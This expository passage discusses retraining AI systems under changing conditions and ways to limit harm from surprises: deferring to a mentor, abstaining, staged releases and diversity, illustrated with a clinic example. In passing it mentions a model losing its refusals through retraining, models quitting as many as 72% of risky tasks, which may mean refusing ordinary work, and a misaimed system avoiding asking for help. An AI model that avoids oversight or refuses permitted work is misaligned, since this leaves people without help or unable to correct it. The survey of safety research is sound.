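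In some other settings, frequent retraining has helped little. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested ten models on two large sets of retail sales and found that retraining less often kept the forecasts about as accurate and cost less. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) reports that less frequent retraining can also make forecasts more stable. In *Machine learning and clinician predictions of antibiotic resistance in Enterobacterales bloodstream infections*, models did about equally well in 2023 with and without retraining, because resistance rates had hardly changed. News changes faster, and Madaan and colleagues found that a language model trained only on news up to January 2012 had 30% higher perplexity on later news than one updated every month.

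These results help in choosing a schedule for ordinary drift. They are weaker evidence about breaks, because a few quiet years of sales data can't show how much harm a slow schedule would do in a year when something fails.

### Predictions that change the data

Retraining can also go wrong because the model influences the data it is retrained on. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects an applicant to default and so charges a higher interest rate. The higher rate makes default more likely, and when the bank retrains its model on the outcome, the data seem to confirm the prediction.

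Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. Retraining a stable model returns the same model. They prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes by a given amount, γ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes with the model or the data. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold. The condition is easier to meet when part of the data doesn't react to the model. The largest permissible ε doubles if at least half of the data don't react, according to *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026).

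When the reaction to a model's predictions is too strong, retraining may never settle. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the model predicts a single number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is one half or more, and 1 if it is lower. Retraining makes the predictions alternate between 1 and 0, and each one is as wrong as possible. Always predicting one half would give the smallest error, but retraining never reaches that prediction. A navigation app would have a similar problem if drivers avoided every road it predicted would be busy.

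Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows how developers can control strong feedback. Suppose people would watch a video for 10 minutes on its merits, and a platform promotes videos with high predictions, so that

watch time = 10 + β × predicted watch time.

If β is 0.5, retraining moves the prediction from 10 minutes to 15, then 17.5, and it approaches 20. If β is 1.2, the prediction goes from 10 to 22 to 36.4 and grows without limit. With β still at 1.2, a penalty on large predictions can halve each new one, so that they approach 12.5 minutes. That is half the 25 minutes people would actually watch, but the predictions still rank the videos by merit if β is the same for every video. Hardt shows that when the environment keeps changing for other reasons, there may be no single stable point.

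### Outcomes that nobody records

Decisions can also limit which labels are available for retraining. A bank doesn't find out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Suppose the clinic confirms diagnoses only for patients the model classifies as ill, which under the old rule means the frequent visitors. After the booking change, these diagnoses show that the test is right for 80% of frequent visitors, so the retrained model uses the test for them.

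For infrequent visitors, the clinic has only its old records, in which most were healthy even if their test was positive. The model therefore continues to classify them all as healthy, although half are now ill. Its accuracy is

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%,

and retraining again will not improve it. The clinic could solve this by confirming the diagnoses of ten randomly chosen infrequent visitors a week. About five would turn out to be ill, compared with one before the change.

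### Losing old skills and safeguards

Even with complete labels, training a neural network on new cases can worsen its performance on old ones, because it uses the same parameters for both. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In the Toronto study, longer training periods led to forgetting, and fine-tuning on more data from community hospitals made the model worse at academic ones. A common precaution is to mix a sample of old cases into each round of training, as the plan in *ExLightNet* does. Language models have a related problem when developers repeatedly train them on model-generated text. Hardt cites work in which this degraded the models, and other work in which adding real data kept them stable.

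Retraining can weaken safety properties in the same way. Suppose a language model has learned to refuse dangerous requests, and its developers then train it on ordinary customer-service conversations. Nothing in the new data reinforces refusal, so the model may become less likely to refuse dangerous requests, even though no one intended this.

Developers can rerun their old tests before they release the new version, but this checks only the skills and safeguards that somebody wrote tests for. Old cases alone also can't show whether a lower score means that the model has forgotten something or that it has changed for a good reason. At the clinic, the old rule is right for 90% of the old patients and the correct new rule for 80%, so a model that switches to the new rule will score lower on those patients.

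Careful checks take time as well. Subasri and colleagues note that regulation doesn't clearly define which parts of a clinical AI system may change after authorisation. If the clinic needed a 12-week review before each update, the wait would add 4,800 errors after a break, though the review might also catch an update that would have done more harm.

### Failures that retraining cannot correct

Regret adds up losses over time, which makes sense when later successes can make up for earlier mistakes. About 1,600 of the clinic's 3,200 unavoidable extra errors are ill patients whom the model classifies as healthy. If the illness is mild, most of them can start treatment a few weeks late and recover. If it kills untreated patients within 8 weeks, their deaths provide the labels the clinic needs to retrain, and the corrected model helps only those who fall ill later.

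A control system that destroys the plant it runs will not get a second round of training there, however short the interval between rounds.

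## Limiting the harm of a surprise: caution, asking for help and diversity

When a single mistake would do too much harm for people to learn by trial and error, they have to aim to survive surprises instead of predicting them. One way is to let the system decide fewer cases. It can abstain (do nothing or follow a trusted fallback) or defer (pass the decision to a person).

Suppose the clinic refers a patient to a doctor whenever the lab test and visit record disagree, and the doctor's examination always gives the right diagnosis. The clinic then relies on the model only when the two inputs agree.

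| Environment | Patients referred | Wrong diagnoses with referral | Wrong diagnoses without it (follow the visit record) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 26% | 2% | 10% |
| World A (visit record fails) | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| World B (lab test fails) | 50% | 5% | 10% |
| New infection imitates the illness | 21% | 22% | 28% |
| Harmless strain replaces half the cases | 26% | 20% | 30% |

Referral helps in both worlds, and nobody has to know which input failed or why. It helps much less in the last two rows, where both inputs are often wrong together and the number of referrals doesn't rise.

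Referral also takes up a lot of doctors' time, because they see a quarter of all patients even when nothing has changed. A clinic could therefore decide how many referrals are as bad as one wrong diagnosis. If the answer is 20, it should refer anyone whose chance of a wrong diagnosis is above 5%. On past data that chance is 31% for patients whose inputs disagree and 2.7% for the rest, so the clinic refers only the first group. In world A the 2.7% rises to 20%, so the clinic should refer everyone, but its calculation still uses the old figure.

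Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that AI systems should request supervision themselves, because people can't watch every action of a growing number of systems. In Plaut's example, a robot that has learned to make coffee on clear worktops finds a vase in the way. Nothing in its training data shows whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. The robot could find out at once by asking a person, but not by collecting more data of the same kind.

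### An agent that assumes the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent that asks for help in this way. It has a mentor, who may be a person or a trusted program, and it works as follows:

1. The agent starts with a set of world-models, which predict what it will observe and how much reward it will get. It gives each one a weight and revises the weights by Bayes' rule.
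2. At each step, it takes the models in order of weight until together they cover more than a chosen share, β, of its total belief.
3. It works out the expected reward of each policy under each of these models, and picks the policy whose lowest figure is highest.
4. It then draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates what the mentor would earn in that world. If this beats its own worst-case figure by more than a random margin, or if its own figure is zero, it lets the mentor act.

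Suppose three world-models have weights of 90%, 7% and 3%. A bold policy would earn 0.9 in the first model and 0.2 in the second, while a careful policy would earn 0.6 and 0.5. If β is 85%, the agent considers only the first model and prefers the bold policy. If β is 95%, it considers the first two models and prefers the careful policy, because its worst result is 0.5, compared with 0.2 for the bold one.

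Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's and that the chance of deferring approaches zero. Their safety result covers any event that has never happened before, such as a kind of accident no designer has described. If β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause it.

The proof puts the two-worlds argument to good use. For any such event, imagine a twin of the true world that is identical until the event occurs and gives zero reward for ever afterwards. Until then, no observation can count against the twin any more than against the truth. If β is high enough, the twin therefore stays among the models that the agent considers, and an action that would cause the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent chooses something else or asks the mentor. Over its whole lifetime,

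chance that the agent causes the event first ≤ (1 − β) / initial weight of the twin.

If the twin starts with a weight of one in a million, keeping this chance below 1% requires a β of 99.999999%. An agent with a β this high takes very unlikely worlds seriously and may ask for help for a long time. Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long this could last, and the calculations are feasible only for very simple sets of world-models.

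The guarantee also requires that the agent's set include the true world, and that a program could recognise the event from the agent's own observations and actions. The clinic's inputs do not identify the booking system, so the guarantee does not cover "relying on the visit record under a new booking system".

The agent must be able to defer to the mentor at any step, and its set of mentor-models must include the mentor's actual policy. People must also trust the mentor not to cause the catastrophe. The mentor doesn't have to recognise the danger, which is an advantage over schemes that rely on a supervisor to spot and stop a dangerous plan. But people usually trust a mentor because of a good record in past environments. A doctor who has learned that frequent visitors tend to be ill might go on believing it under the new booking system, and deferring to the doctor would then lead to the same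 mistake.

### When the agent can stop asking

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use a measure of how similar two cases are instead of beliefs about possible worlds. Each decision in their model has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these chances, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. Doing well on average is not enough, because an agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

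They first prove that, in general, an agent that doesn't keep asking for help at a steady rate is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 sections, and the mentor's answer in one section reveals nothing about the others. Each wrong action has, on average, a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. If the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps, at least 9,000 sections never get an answer. It guesses wrong in about half of those, so it takes about 450,000 risky steps. Its chance of getting through them all without a catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would certainly have avoided one.

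The agent can do much better under two conditions:

- Copying what the mentor did in a similar case adds a risk of at most a constant times the distance between the two cases. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalisation.
- The mentor's policy belongs to a known set of policies that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless.

The algorithm gives more weight to candidate policies that match the mentor's answers, and it occasionally asks for help at random to keep the weights up to date. It also asks before taking an action if the present case is too far from every earlier case in which the mentor took that action. The weighting keeps mistakes rare, while asking about unfamiliar cases limits the harm each one can do. As the number of steps grows, both the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor and its rate of asking approach zero.

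The guaranteed fall can be extremely slow. If n numbers describe each case, the bound on the total number of questions grows roughly as

T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

If one number describes each case, halving the guaranteed upper limit on how often the agent asks for help takes 64 times as many steps, and if ten numbers describe each case, it takes about 4.4 trillion times as many. This limit is for the worst case, so a real agent might need to ask far fewer questions.

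*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to environments in which actions permanently change what happens later. In the paper's example, one of two untried actions leads to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward, so an agent that can learn about an action only by trying it has to guess. Some earlier theories compare an agent with the best possible result from wherever it has ended up, so an agent stuck with low reward counts as a success. Plaut and colleagues instead start the agent and the mentor from the same point and compare their total rewards. They prove that the agent's average shortfall and its rate of asking for help can still both approach zero.

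Plaut acknowledges that the algorithm needs perfect measurements of similarity, which is unrealistic. Even perfect measurements would not help at the clinic, where patients' inputs still look familiar after the booking change, so the agent would have no reason to ask the mentor. Local generalisation fails here because the mentor's old answer is no longer safe even for identical inputs.

Recognising unfamiliarity was also hard in the video game in which an agent learned to run right instead of collecting the coin. In Plaut's experiment, the coin had moved and the agent could hand over to a mentor for the rest of a level. Some sophisticated detectors, including an ensemble, did no better than handing over at random at the start of a level. One of the two best methods handed over with a fixed probability at every time step, so the longer an agent had been stuck, the more likely it was to have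 asked for help. Plaut notes that this works because running to the wall does no harm. If reaching the wrong goal had been fatal, many of the requests would have come too late.

### Caution without a mentor

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that cannot ask for help. At each step, it can abstain and receive a reward of zero, or follow a policy it learned earlier and receive a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy works well on one familiar input, and its reward changes only gradually as inputs become less similar to that one.

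Their algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the familiar input, and abstains wherever results have shown that acting is harmful. If the inputs keep coming from one fixed distribution, the average loss compared with perfect choices approaches zero. But if every input is far from the familiar one, no algorithm can guarantee this. Suppose 1,000 inputs all lie at a distance of 1,000. In one world, acting always earns 1 point, so an agent that never acts misses out on 1,000 points. In another, the reward starts at 1 and falls by 1 for each unit of distance, so acting even once loses 999 points. The agent can't find out which world it is in without risking that loss.

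### Telling language models when to quit

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple form of abstention. The researchers gave 12 language models 144 tasks involving tools such as bank accounts, medical records and smart locks. The users' instructions were harmless but left out important details. A language model simulated the tools, and another model, Qwen3-32B, scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness.

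Each model did the tasks with three prompts: a standard prompt, the same prompt with a sentence allowing it to quit, and one with detailed instructions on when it had to quit. The detailed instructions required it to quit if, for example, it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. Simply allowing models to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. The detailed instructions raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The table compares the standard prompt with the detailed instructions for five of the models.

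| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 → 1.14 | 1.06 → 1.12 | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

The small loss of helpfulness is limited evidence that models stay useful when they can quit. Most models had scored only about 1 out of 3 to begin with, so their scores couldn't fall far, and all the tasks were designed to be risky. A model that quits 72% of such tasks might also quit many ordinary ones, which the experiment didn't measure. Plaut also points out that there was no comparison with a prompt that stressed safety without mentioning quitting, so the improvement may not come from quitting itself. The risk was also a known unknown, because the models had been told to look out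 for missing information.

### Protections that need no list of causes

Some precautions limit the damage even when the system has had no warning. The most direct is a limit on exposure. If a program can make at most 50 payments a day of at most £100 each, it can't lose more than £5,000 a day, whatever goes wrong, as long as the bank, not the program, enforces the limits.

A staged release limits exposure to something new while people find out whether it works. Suppose a chain of 100 clinics, each seeing 1,000 patients a week, has a new diagnostic model that should be right for 92% of patients, up from 90% with the old one. Diagnoses take 8 weeks to confirm. The chain can release the model everywhere at once or try it at one clinic for 10 weeks first. If the model has an unforeseen fault, it is right for only 50% of patients until the chain sees the first confirmed diagnoses and restores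 the old model.

| | Full release | One clinic first |
|---|---|---|
| Extra errors if the model has the fault | 320,000 | 3,200 |
| Errors avoided in the first 10 weeks if it works | 20,000 | 200 |

The trial prevents 316,800 errors in the first case and adds 19,800 in the second, so it is worthwhile if the chance of such a fault is above about 6%. The chain has to estimate how likely and how serious a fault might be, but it doesn't have to know what the fault is.

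The chain could introduce its new booking system in the same way. Starting with one clinic would limit the damage to 3,200 extra errors before the first diagnoses arrived, even if nobody had realised that booking could affect diagnosis. But the chain would have to compare accuracy clinic by clinic, because its overall average would fall only from 90% to 89.6%. A trial at one clinic would also probably miss a fault that affects one clinic in 100. And the chain couldn't start with one clinic if the lab test's supplier changed a chemical for every customer at once.

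The trial limits the harm only if it is reversible, meaning that the chain can quickly restore the old model. Similarly, a program that moves unwanted files to an archive instead of deleting them lets people recover any they later find they need.

Slack is spare capacity that looks wasteful until something goes wrong. Lehman and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that carries more fuel than it needs to reach its destination. The clinic's referral scheme also needs slack. In normal times it sends 260 patients a week to a doctor, but in world A it sends 500. If the doctors can see only 300 a week, 1,600 patients will be waiting after 8 weeks.

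A fallback should not share the main system's inputs. If the clinic stops trusting its model and returns to an older rule that also uses the visit record, it gains nothing in world A. A doctor's examination is a better fallback, but less so if the doctor first looks at how often the patient visits.

### Evolution and unforeseen change

Lehman and colleagues look to biology for a more general kind of protection. They call an agent robust to unknown unknowns if it succeeds, or at least fails gracefully, in situations that nobody could foresee. They argue that machine learning largely overlooks such robustness, which evolution often produces. Zebra mussels, for example, crossed from Europe to North America's Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s and spread rapidly, although their ancestors had never lived there.

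Lehman and colleagues contrast the usual approach, anticipate-and-train, with a strategy they call diversify-and-filter. Anticipate-and-train means training one policy on the problems that developers can foresee. In diversify-and-filter, a process keeps producing varied solutions, and those that can't cope with whatever happens next disappear. The researchers say that evolution, market competition and science largely work this way.

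They attribute evolution's success to four features. Selection never ends, so a lineage can still die out after millions of years. New variants keep appearing. Each species is part of other species' environment, so its adaptations create new problems for them that no designer had to think of. Evolution can also change anything about an organism, including how it learns.

Reinforcement learning usually lacks these features. In its standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, the rewards and the probabilities of what follows each action are fixed. Researchers have extended the model to uncertain or varying environments, but Lehman and colleagues object that the designer still has to specify how the environment can vary. They make the same objection to meta-learning, in which a system trains on many tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly, because somebody has to choose the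 range of tasks.

Their other criticisms concern time and risk. Most algorithms discount later rewards. With a discount of 1% per step, a loss of 10,000 points 1,000 steps away counts for less than half a point. Training also usually treats episodes as separate, so a robot may learn to finish each task slightly faster even if this wears out its motors. Maximising the average reward ignores how widely results vary. And developers typically train a single policy but release many copies, so hundreds of self-driving cars might all fail on the same day in the same rare weather.

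Lehman and colleagues conclude from this that optimising against listed risks can make a system more vulnerable to unlisted ones, because training rewards it for relying on the designers' assumptions. They support the claim with reasoning and the example of the 2007 mortgage crisis, not with an experiment.

The clinic shows that the claim can be true. Suppose the builders start with the mixed rule, which is right for 67% of patients in both world A and world B. They then list one risk, a faulty lab test, and optimise against it by following the visit record instead. This raises accuracy in world B to 90% but lowers it in world A to 50%. If they had instead listed the risk that receptionists might record visits wrongly, they would have switched to the lab test, and accuracy in world A would have risen to 80%, even though the new booking system was still not on the list. So preparing for a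 listed risk can help or harm, depending on whether the unlisted risk affects the same part of the system.

### What selection costs

Lehman and colleagues suggest several ways to bring diversify-and-filter into machine learning. Developers could train many different solutions to the same tasks and discard those that fail on unusual tests. They could also build simulated worlds in which agents keep creating new problems for one another, or train competing language models on text in the order people wrote it.

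Selection works by eliminating what fails. If 1,000 lineages each have a 50% chance of surviving any given catastrophe, about one is left after ten catastrophes. This may be acceptable for a population of bacteria or a market of small firms, but a country with one electricity grid can't let it fail in order to learn which design was wrong. Developers can let simulated grids fail instead, but selection then favours designs that survive what the simulator can produce.

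The survivor's record may also be weak evidence of robustness. In this example all the lineages were equally fragile, so the one that survived ten catastrophes was lucky, and its chance of surviving the next is still 50%. Suppose instead that half the lineages had a 90% chance of surviving each catastrophe and the other half 50%. A lineage that has survived ten is then about 357 times as likely to be of the sturdier kind, and its chance of surviving an eleventh is almost 90%. Survival is evidence of robustness only under the linking assumption that lineages differ in some trait that will also matter next time. Selection also needs a favourable mix of variants to start with, as the example of the imaginary creatures tested on numbers showed. Lehman and colleagues themselves mention the trilobites, which flourished for more than 200 million years and then died out. The zebra mussel is a selected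 example too, since a species that dies in a ballast tank attracts little attention.

The clinic chain would learn little from diversity. If ten of its 100 clinics followed the lab test, they would lose 10 points of accuracy in normal times. In world A, their results would show that the test rule still works, but the chain could learn this from any clinic's confirmed diagnoses, because every clinic records both inputs. Diversity is more useful when people can judge a policy only by using it, or when it keeps one failure from affecting everywhere at once.

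### What triggers caution, and whether the default is safe

Caution and selection are compatible, since selection has itself produced simple forms of caution. Lehman and colleagues point out that toads avoid large moving things and that mammals' fears favour false alarms over missed predators. They also think it is wise not to eat an unfamiliar mushroom, even if it looks like a mixture of edible kinds. But they doubt that recognising novelty is enough, because the right response depends on the situation. Plaut would have the system ask someone, which helps if the system cooperates, but accepts that a system with the wrong aims might avoid asking. Plaut intends the approach for training systems, not for catching bad ones after release.

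Something also has to trigger the caution, such as a conflict between inputs, an unfamiliar case or an alarm. When the harmless strain replaces half the cases at the clinic, none of these signs appears until the diagnoses arrive. Permanent precautions, such as a spending limit or spare fuel, don't need a trigger, but they are a constant burden and people must decide their size in advance.

The default action must be safe as well. Liaw and Plaut assume that abstaining is always safe, and the clinic relies on doctors being able to diagnose the illness when the model can't. An agent that quits halfway through moving a company's records may leave them in a worse state than if it had never started or had carried on. A self-driving car that stops whenever it is unsure is usually safe on a quiet street, but not on a railway crossing.
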